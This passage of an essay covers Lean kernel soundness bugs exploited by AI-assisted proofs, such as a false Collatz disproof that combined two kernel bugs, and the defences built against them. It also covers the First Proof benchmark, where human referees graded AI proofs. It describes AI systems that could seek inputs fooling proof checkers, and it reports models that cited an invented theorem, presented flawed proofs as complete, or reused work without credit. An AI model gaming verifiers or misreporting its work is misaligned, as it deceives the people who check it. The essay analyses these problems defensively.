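Compiling the code is usually simple, but Lean can run programs while it compiles a file, so code from an unknown source could in principle delete the user's files. Buzzard therefore compiled Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a sandbox, which isolates the code from the rest of the computer. His own computer ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could say nothing about the proof until he had seen it compile, and the company lent him a machine with 500 gigabytes of memory.

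Lean's `#print axioms` command lists the axioms a proof depends on. The bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem from Trail of Bits needed a fourth axiom, beyond Lean's three standard ones, because it used `native_decide`. This tactic settles a statement by compiling and running a program. That is much faster than having the kernel do the calculation, but it makes the proof depend on the correctness of Lean's compiler.

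In this case, the compiler and the logic disagreed about a function that extracts part of a text. For a one-byte piece at an extremely large position, the function's definition in Lean gives an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole text. Lean could therefore prove that the same piece was both empty and not empty, and any statement can be proved from a contradiction. The researchers found the fault while using GPT-5.6 to review code. The Lean developers merged a fix for the memory error within about three hours and corrected the remaining disagreement five days after the report.

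The list of axioms can also change when nobody has edited the file. Artificial Wasteland gives a one-line theorem about even numbers for which Lean 4.35.0 lists two of the standard axioms and Lean 4.36.0 lists all three. The newer release changed the proof of a background fact, and that proof now uses choice. An auditor should therefore check that every axiom on the list is acceptable, not just that the list is unchanged.

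### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is about repeatedly applying one rule to a positive whole number: if the number is even, halve it, and if it is odd, multiply it by 3 and add 1. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, written with the help of AI, that the conjecture is false. The proof contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's kernel and nanoda, a separate kernel written in Rust, accepted it. The security advisory *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) notes that the axiom listing was empty.

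Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a small proof of falsity and reported it as issue #14576. Every proposition follows from falsity, so the problem was not specific to the Collatz conjecture. Lean had a soundness bug, an error that lets a proof checker accept a proof of something false. According to de Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), the developers pushed a fix one hour after the report. The corrected version, described in Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), came out the same day.

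The bug concerned types that contain collections of themselves. A harmless example is a tree in which each node holds a list of smaller trees:

```lean
inductive Tree where
  | node (children : List Tree)
```

To handle a tree type defined using a `List` of trees, the kernel generates a special version of `List` for trees and checks that version. Some container types take an extra parameter that their contents never mention. The kernel left this parameter out of the version it generated, so it never checked the expression supplied for it. An ill-typed expression there was enough to derive falsity.

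Ordinary Lean source code can't trigger the bug, because the translation step checks the parameter before the kernel receives it. A *metaprogram*, a program that runs inside Lean and builds definitions, can skip this check by sending its definitions directly to the kernel. Some people suggested restricting metaprograms, but De Moura calls this misguided because an attacker could also write Lean's compiled files by hand. The kernel has to reject bad input without relying on any other part of the system.

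### Why the second kernel accepted it too

Nanoda checked the expression that Lean's kernel skipped, but the version Kumar used had a different bug. When a term took one part out of a structure, as `h.left` takes the first half of a pair, that version didn't confirm which type of structure the part came from, so it accepted the expression.

Jeremy Chen reported the nanoda bug, and nanoda's developer fixed it, a week before Gopinathan reported the Lean bug. The current version of nanoda would therefore have rejected the disproof. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix to Lean's kernel, suggested that both bugs were found around the same time because AI models had recently become good enough to find them.

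A second kernel protects well against accidents, because a mistaken proof that triggers a bug in one kernel is very unlikely to trigger an unrelated bug in the other. But a model that searches for any input both kernels accept can combine the two bugs on purpose. An AI that learns to get proofs accepted has a reason to search this way, so people who check its work should treat it as a possible attacker, as they would an unknown programmer.

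Finding such a combination takes the skill of a security researcher, but it gives no information about the Collatz conjecture.

### More bugs and more kernels

People using AI found more kernel bugs before and after the Collatz episode. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) describes one that Patrick Hulin found with GPT-5.6 Sol and that the developers fixed six days before the Collatz bug. It could be exploited only if the malicious code ran in the same process as the kernel, so it did not affect comparator, which replays proofs separately, though comparator did accept proofs that used the Collatz bug. People using Claude also found seven bugs in Rocq's kernel.

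According to de Moura's postmortem, the developers added tests for the exploit to a public collection for comparing kernels and made the kernel check the neglected parameters properly. They also set the online version of comparator to run nanoda by default, with daily updates so that it doesn't fall behind on fixes again. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI searched the kernel with an AI specialized in cybersecurity and found several more programming mistakes, all of which nanoda caught. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), a soundness bug fixed in August, other than the Collatz one, would have got past comparator unless someone also ran a second kernel.

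In September the developers closed three more routes to a proof of falsity, which Selsam had found with OpenAI's internal models. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describes them:

- The kernel remembered which expressions it had found equal and drew conclusions from chains of them. Its answer to a question could therefore depend on which questions had come before. Nanoda caught proofs that exploited this.
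- When the kernel could not tell whether something was a proposition, it answered "no" instead of rejecting the input. This let data escape from a proof, which under proof irrelevance can make different numbers equal. Nanoda accepted the bogus proof as well.
- Lean's runtime counts how many places use each object in memory, and the count could overflow. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could use this to corrupt the kernel's data. Kernels that don't use Lean's runtime were safe.

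All three bugs need deliberately constructed input, so a mathematician who checks only their own work would not trigger them by accident. Brossard quotes de Moura's forecast that this is "going to keep happening" because AI is good at exploiting such bugs.

By October there was a stronger defence. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) announced `lake check`, a command that exports a project and rechecks it in a sandbox. With the option `--paranoid`, it also runs four additional kernels and a version of the official one that stops if its memory becomes corrupted. The four include con-leche, one of the two verified kernels that later accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Claude wrote con-leche and its consistency proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, meaning that one can interpret its types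 as sets and its theorems as true statements about them. Falsity has no such interpretation, so by this theorem con-leche cannot accept a proof of it.

Con-leche, a verified kernel, uses 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel to check Mathlib, and finishes in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

The consistency proof is itself a Lean proof, which the official kernel checked, so a bug in that kernel could in theory have caused it to accept an invalid proof. The proof would have had to exploit the bug, and people can recheck it with kernels that don't share it. De Moura worries more about the compiler and runtime that con-leche needs to run. So Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust program, con-ron, and then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust code in Lean, to prove that con-ron follows the same algorithm. A fault in Lean's compiler could make con-leche give a wrong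 result, but Rust's compiler is very unlikely to have the same fault.

### How much belongs in a kernel

Paulson, the creator of Isabelle, drew a different lesson from the Collatz episode, arguing in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that Lean's kernel does too much. In systems based on set theory or simple type theory, the kernel implements a few basic rules. Recursive functions and types such as `Tree` are built from those rules outside the kernel, so a mistake in them can't make the logic inconsistent. Lean's kernel has special rules for such types, and the bug was in those rules. Paulson concedes that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, though fewer than some other systems, and recommends HOL Light or HOL4 to anyone who cares most about soundness.

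Paulson also thinks that storing complete proofs for a second checker is wasted effort. He knew of no case where an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed, and he compares the practice to towing a spare car that breaks down whenever the first one does. De Moura replies in effect that the Collatz disproof needed two different bugs, one of them already fixed, and that stored proofs allow a kernel to run in its own process.

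Nanoda caught all the faults that Selsam had found by August, so a second checker is worth having, even though Nanoda missed one in September. The Lean developers are now working on simpler kernels, which is close to what Paulson wanted.

Carneiro writes that news of inconsistencies in Coq, caused by the interaction of many features, encouraged Lean's authors to keep the kernel small. Nobody ever reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous version. The contrast with the summer of 2026 may have less to do with differences between the two kernels than with how hard people looked, because nobody had used a model like GPT-5.6 Sol to look for bugs in Lean 3.

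### What each check catches

*What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, by the pseudonymous Sonny, tries the available checks on seven tiny files that all compile. One contains a legitimate proof. Of the other six, five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and one makes 1 a prime number. Listing the axioms exposes two of these six. A third skips the kernel, and only replaying the proof exposes it. The other three tamper with definitions or types, and every automated check accepts them, including a separate kernel written in Rust.

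These results fit the real cases:

| Fault | Example | What catches it |
|---|---|---|
| gap or unapproved axiom | a lemma with `sorry` | axiom listing, comparator |
| trust in compiled code | the tiny "proof" of Fermat | axiom listing, comparator |
| code that interferes with the running kernel | the bug found with GPT-5.6 Sol | comparator |
| bug in the official kernel | the Collatz "disproof" | a second kernel without a matching bug |
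| proof of a different theorem | the code for Lech's conjecture | a person who compares it with the paper |
| misleading definition or notation | the Goldbach lookalike | a person who reads the statement and its definitions |

Comparator checks a proof against a trusted statement that somebody has to supply. Mathlib contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis long before the proof existed. For the paper on Lech's conjecture, the statement in the folder of statements for comparator is Corollary 5.4. Comparator can confirm that the proof establishes this corollary, but it cannot detect that the corollary falls short of the result announced in the paper's title.

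More computing also cannot replace the reading in the last two rows. Karazoupis's lookalike passed six kernels, and running more would have made no difference. Another AI could compare a formal statement with a paper, and would probably catch an unlucky subtraction like this one. But its verdict would be an opinion, like a referee's, without a kernel's guarantee.

Size also makes automated checking difficult. De Moura mentions a repository of more than 50 million lines for a single theorem and proposals for libraries of over a billion lines. The present method, which exports everything and has each kernel recheck it from scratch, will not scale to these sizes. He wants kernels that can check only what has changed.

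### Belief in Lean as an appeal to authority

Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, thinks that mathematicians who have not followed a proof should not say they know the theorem is true, even if it has passed all these checks. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he writes that he believes results verified in Lean but that this belief is "basically an appeal to authority".

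Friedman's argument starts from how mathematicians become convinced. He borrows an example from the writer David Bessis, that a straight line meets a circle in at most two points. A doubter can try to picture a line that meets the circle a third time, and becomes convinced by failing. The philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes describes proof as a dialogue between a prover and a skeptic who gives way only when forced to. Friedman thinks a kernel mechanizes the skeptic's part, so a mathematician who reads the certificate gains none of the understanding that comes from playing it. He also objects that people called OpenAI's 372 problems "solved" on the day of the release, before mathematicians could examine them.

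Hales values formal proof for another reason. He wants mathematics to be consistent and reliable enough to support science and civilization, and a kernel helps because it checks every step of a proof, however long. Part of his case for Lean is that its logic is not exotic. Benjamin Werner showed in 1997 that standard set theory can be translated into the kind of type theory behind Lean. A version of that type theory can also be translated back into set theory with extra axioms, which assert the existence of very large infinite sets. Carneiro later proved a consistency result of this sort for Lean itself. A mathematician who trusts set theory with those axioms has no separate reason to distrust Lean's rules, so the remaining doubts are whether the software is correct and whether the formal statement matches the intended theorem.

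Friedman and Hales are mostly answering different questions. A certificate can justify using a theorem without explaining it, and mathematicians have long used theorems whose proofs they never read, trusting the referees. A kernel's check is easier to test than a referee's, because anyone with a large enough computer can repeat it. How much a reader must still read or take on trust depends on the theorem. The Riemann hypothesis takes four lines plus Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, while the classification of finite simple groups takes some 5,600 lines of definitions.

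## Research questions graded by mathematicians

Mathematicians write most of their proofs in prose, and readers judge more than whether each step follows. First Proof, a project run by university mathematicians, tests AI on proofs of this kind. The organizers collect questions that researchers have answered in their own work but not yet published, so a model can't look up the answers. AI systems reply with written proofs, and experts read them. The project held three rounds in 2026.

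### Ten questions in February

In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) set ten questions from their own work in fields ranging from algebraic topology to numerical linear algebra. Each of the group's eleven members contributed at most one question. Most of the questions were lemmas from longer papers, and each had a human proof of about five pages or less. The group published the questions with encrypted answers and released the answers on 13 February. Anyone could test any AI system on the questions, and nobody graded the results officially.

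Tamara Kolda's question resembled programming. It asked for a fast way to solve for a grid W of unknown numbers, with n rows and r columns, using a large table of data with missing entries. With n = 1,000 and r = 10 there are 10,000 unknowns, and the standard method takes about 10,000³ = 10¹² steps. A faster method starts from a guess and keeps improving it, multiplying the guess by an enormous matrix each time. Doing the work in the right order makes this multiplication fast. Multiplying W by an n × n matrix first takes n²r = 10⁷ steps, and each known entry of the table then needs only r more, which adds another 10⁷ steps for a million known entries.

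The best answer that Kolda got from a public model needed less computing than her own solution and contained an idea she had missed. She then searched for the idea and found it in an existing paper, which the model had not cited.

Google DeepMind's Aletheia produced answers to six questions and none for the other four. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, report that the experts they consulted accepted all six, though only five of seven accepted the answer to Problem 8. None of the seven found an error, but most thought that parts of the argument were vague, and they disagreed about whether such a proof was "publishable after minor revisions". Nobody intervened while Aletheia worked, but the team ran two versions and used its own expertise to choose the better answer.

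OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) lists five answers as probably correct and withdraws an earlier claim to a sixth. OpenAI staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a promising strategy, and for some problems they picked the best of several attempts.

Together the two companies solved as many as eight of the ten problems, at least partially, according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. The best public models had solved two in the organizers' own trials, and outside groups using public models solved one more. The organizers changed the rules because they could not tell whether the companies had better models, more elaborate systems, or more human help than they disclosed.

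### Thirty referees in June

The organizers ran every system themselves in the second round, which Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) describe in *First Proof Second Batch*. Seventeen mathematicians contributed ten problems with human proofs of up to eight pages. The organizers had first tested candidate problems on several leading models with a 30-minute limit, and those models solved none of the ten they chose. The scores therefore probably understate how many everyday lemmas AI can prove.

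Each entry had to be a program that used only publicly available models. It received all ten problems at once and had 24 hours to answer them without human help. First Proof published the answers, the logs and the code. Castelvecchi (2026) notes in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* that these conditions excluded Aletheia and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. OpenAI entered ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. Three academic teams entered harnesses, which are programs that call a model many times and have its work checked.

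Thirty experts graded the answers, which were labeled with animal names instead of the systems' names. Two or three referees read each answer and graded it "essentially flawless", "minor revisions", "major revisions" or "reject". The top two grades counted as passes. An answer with a mathematical error could still earn "minor revisions" if the referee was confident that an expert could fix the error and that the fix wouldn't need checking. A correct and comprehensible proof passed even if its writing or citations were poor.

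| System | Main model | Passes out of 10 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro by itself | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | $1,014 |

The UCLA harness passed the same five problems as ChatGPT alone, at 41 times the cost. ProofCouncil lost Problem 6 to a server error, while the other two systems built on GPT-5.5 Pro earned the top grade on it. Momus also had technical faults during its run.

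Three problems were not solved by any system. Lauren Williams, one of the organizers, told Castelvecchi that these were not necessarily harder than the rest but tended to be further from anything in the literature.

### What counts as an answer

Problem 3 shows how much the referees had to decide. It involves tossing coins that each land heads with probability p and have weights adding up to 1. The total weight of the heads is p on average. The task is to find every p for which this total is at least p with probability at least p, for any choice of weights.

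Many values fail. Give two coins equal weight and let p lie between ½ and 1. The heads then weigh at least p only if both coins land heads, which has probability p², and p² is less than p. With three equal coins and p between ⅓ and ½, at least two must land heads, which has probability 3p² − 2p³. This falls short of p by

p − 3p² + 2p³ = p(1 − p)(1 − 2p),

which is positive whenever p is below ½. So the inequality fails for every p between ⅓ and 1 except ½ itself.

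Nobody knows the full answer for p below ⅓. Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, who set the problem, proved the inequality for all p up to 10⁻⁴⁶ by connecting it with a conjecture about sums of numbers that has been open for almost 40 years. ProofCouncil missed this connection but proved the inequality for p = 1/k with k any positive whole number, and for p = 2/k with k at least 6, which appears to be new. Each answer covers values of p that the other doesn't, and all three referees passed ProofCouncil's answer. A kernel could have checked each of these theorems, but not whether a partial list of values was a good enough answer to "for which p?".

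### What referees praised and faulted

ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 5 impressed the referees most. The problem asks whether a heat equation with random noise and a sharp push at zero can settle into more than one long-run pattern. The mathematicians who wrote the problem had needed four or five weeks to prove that it can't. ProofCouncil proved this differently, with a stronger intermediate result, and all three referees rated the proof essentially flawless.

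Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, reports that the systems were good at finding obscure references and trying well-worn techniques. In one case a system carried through a strategy that the people who posed the problem had considered but found too tedious to pursue. This ability to carry out tedious work is useful in research and helps explain how AI agents write compilers and formalize long proofs.

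The systems were weak at crediting earlier work. Problem 2 concerned a variant of a theorem about how short a strip of paper can be and still be twisted into a Möbius band. Richard Schwartz had proved the original theorem, which had been an open problem for nearly 50 years. Three systems solved the variant by adapting Schwartz's proof, in places keeping even his labels B, T, D and H. Two of them didn't cite his paper, and the third cited it only for a different part of the argument. Abouzaid and colleagues say that a human author would have faced a charge of plagiarism.

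Referees also complained that answers explained routine steps in great detail but rushed the hard ones. On Problem 4, set by Larry Guth, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, attributed it to an earlier paper by Guth, and deduced the result in a few lines. Guth's paper contains no such theorem. In Lean, the invented theorem would have shown up as a `sorry` or a new axiom.

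Lean would have been less help with Momus's answer to Problem 10, which used a made-up, incorrect definition of the property in question. Only someone who knows the subject would notice the error.

### Nine out of ten in October

Five systems entered the third round, and 30 reviewers again graded the answers. The rules, described in First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), now called for separate marks for correctness, exposition and attribution. The organizers raised the limit on human proofs to 12 pages. They also gave negative marks for wrong answers, so that leaving a problem blank would score better than answering it wrongly.

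First Proof (2026) reported that ProofCouncil, now using mainly OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved nine problems for $1,888. Astra by itself solved seven for $36. Every problem was solved by at least one system. The open-weight entrant, built on Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which anyone can download, solved none at a cost of about $2,000.

The other two entrants were Anthropic's Siege, which left some problems blank, and an academic harness called MerLean.

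First Proof says ProofCouncil's score of nine is two more than in June, which implies a June score of seven. The published decisions add up to six, so the organizers presumably credited the problem lost to the server error. OpenAI's score rose from five to seven. Ten problems are too few to measure such changes precisely, since a system with a 50% chance on each problem would get seven or more right about one time in six. The fall in cost from $117 to $36 is easier to trust.

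The quality of the writing improved less than correctness. Reviewers judged the citations adequate in only four of Astra's ten answers and seven of ProofCouncil's. A third of ProofCouncil's answers received negative average marks for exposition.

### Questions that Lean can't pose

In the February round, Lauren Williams asked for a random process that moves between certain arrangements and, in the long run, spends a prescribed share of its time in each. A complicated formula gives the shares. The best answers she got used Metropolis–Hastings, a standard method that works for any shares. For example, if there are two states, A and B, with shares ⅓ and ⅔, the process always moves from A to B, and moves from B to A with probability ½, the ratio of the two shares. In the long run, it moves from A to B in ⅓ × 1 of its steps and from B to A in ⅔ × ½ of them. Both equal ⅓, so the shares do not change.

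This recipe gives no insight into the formula, because it starts from the shares. Williams had foreseen this and asked for a "nontrivial" process, one whose rules don't use the formula. Lean can't express this condition as a property of the process, because it treats two functions as equal if they agree on every input. No proposition about a process can therefore be true under one description and false under another. One could define a formal language of descriptions and state the condition there, but somebody would still have to decide which descriptions count as trivial.

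Problem 9 in the June round was similar. It asked for a combinatorial interpretation of certain whole numbers, which means a natural collection of objects that they count. The number 6, for example, counts the ways to choose two cards from four. Here is a careless formal version of the request, with a proof:

```lean
theorem counts_something (c : ℕ) : ∃ S : Finset ℕ, S.card = c :=
  ⟨Finset.range c, Finset.card_range c⟩
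```

`Finset ℕ` is the type of finite sets of natural numbers, and `Finset.range c` is the set of numbers from 0 to c − 1, which has c members. The theorem therefore proves only that every natural number is the size of some finite set, which is trivial. ProofCouncil found a genuine interpretation, which the referees thought was the nicest of the AI answers. They found it simpler than the human answer, but more contrived and less natural. Specialists agree well enough on what "natural" means to use the word in a report, but no one has a definition that a kernel could apply.

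### Understanding as the purpose of mathematics

William Thurston, who won a Fields Medal for his work in geometry, argued in "On Proof and Progress in Mathematics" (1994) that the purpose of mathematics is to advance human understanding, and that proving theorems is only part of this. He wrote that after he proved a series of striking theorems as a young man about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, other mathematicians left the field. They assumed he would soon solve its remaining problems, and his papers gave them results without the ways of thinking behind them. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into giving others the background and mental pictures they needed to join in.

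Abouzaid and colleagues, who organize First Proof, hold a similar view. They point out that Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture was possible only because Thurston had found a new way to think about geometric objects and Richard Hamilton had invented a new kind of dynamics. Their project tests the last and best-specified stage of research, when the question and the framework already exist. In June they wrote that they had no concrete proposals for measuring whether AI can produce interesting conjectures or useful definitions.

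Daniel Litt takes the argument further in an essay prompted by the February results. He imagines a library, written by superintelligent AI, that contains every possible proof. Mathematicians there could never prove anything new, but Litt thinks they would be thrilled and start work immediately, because they would have plenty to do reading and digesting the proofs. He told Scientific American, "The job now is to try to understand things."

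A real library of this kind is beginning to form. The 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis settles the question, but extracting an explanation from it would take a great deal of human or AI effort. Litt considers that effort mathematics too, so on his view a test that stops once a proof exists leaves out most of the work.

The case for a kernel is that a fluent, confident style, which makes a human referee's job harder, has no effect on it. Litt himself complained that the February models had produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage", with overstated results from the literature or a crucial mistake deep in a tedious calculation. In June, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro presented its answer to Problem 5 as a complete proof, but it misquoted a theorem, and Abouzaid and colleagues think a non-expert would have had trouble finding the error.

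Human grading is also slow and sometimes inconsistent. Marking 39 answers took 30 experts, most of whom met for two days, and they spent a long time debating whether a gap in one answer to Problem 8 called for rejection or major revisions. They would disagree more about matters of taste, such as elegance or importance. Models trained to earn high marks for these qualities might learn what pleases judges, whereas a model trained against a sound kernel has to produce valid proofs.

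This is a good reason to use kernels to check correctness, but there is more to mathematics than correctness. In the October round, referees marked exposition and attribution separately and found weaknesses that a correctness score would have hidden. The choice of questions is harder to mark, because the value of a definition or conjecture becomes clear only when other people use it. That can take decades, and by then the model that proposed it will be obsolete.

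### Coding scores and mathematics scores

The remaining argument for treating a compiler as evidence of mathematical ability is that programming and mathematics draw on the same skills. One can test this by checking, across many AI models, whether those that are better at programming are also better at mathematics.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) analysed the scores of many models on many benchmarks. The dominant pattern was that a model that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on the rest, whatever the subject. The next strongest pattern separated coding from mathematics to some extent. It distinguished models, Claude above all, that were good at agentic work, including much of practical programming, but comparatively weak at vision and mathematics.

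The dominant dimension would appear if skill at code carried over to mathematics, but it would also appear if both depended on something else. Suppose that each model has a level of resources g, which covers computing power, training data and the developer's effort. Let its coding score be g + u and its mathematics score be g + v, where u and v are unrelated to each other and to g, and each has variance 1. If g has variance s², the correlation between the two scores is

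s² / (s² + 1).

Across several generations of models, g varies a great deal. With s² = 4, the correlation is 0.8, even though learning to code does not improve mathematical ability in this example. Among models of one generation, with s² = ¼, the correlation falls to 0.2. A high correlation across all models is therefore weak evidence of a shared skill. A high correlation among models with similar training budgets and release dates would be better evidence.

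The October round gives a rough idea of how far AI's ability in research mathematics can lag behind its ability to write compilers. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that open-weight models were about four months behind the leading closed models on general benchmarks. First Proof's reviewers found Kimi K3 generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025, so it was at least ten months behind on research mathematics when it was tested. Yet DeepSeek V4 Flash, another Chinese model, had written its $44 C compiler by August. Because these are different models, the comparison doesn't prove that a single model can write a compiler and fail at research mathematics, but it does suggest that models become able to write compilers first.

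Epoch AI's analysis dates from 2025, and its second pattern may no longer hold. Claude has formalized Fermat's Last Theorem and contributed to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so it is hard to call Claude weak at mathematics now.

Evidence for a shared skill is stronger where the mathematics is written in Lean. Galois, the formal verification company, reported in *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* that Claude Code, a general programming agent, was better at Lean than models trained specifically to prove theorems. The report was based on practical experience, not a controlled trial. The Erdős study also supports this. The simple agent built on the general-purpose Gemini solved all nine problems and the specialized AlphaProof solved none by itself, though another Gemini agent had already solved those nine.

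Much of the work in writing a long Lean proof is programming. An agent has to search a library for the right function, read error messages, split a job into files and repair what a change has broken. A general coding agent practises all of this on ordinary software. A general model may also have had more computing power and data than a specialized prover, which would give it an advantage even if coding practice contributed nothing.
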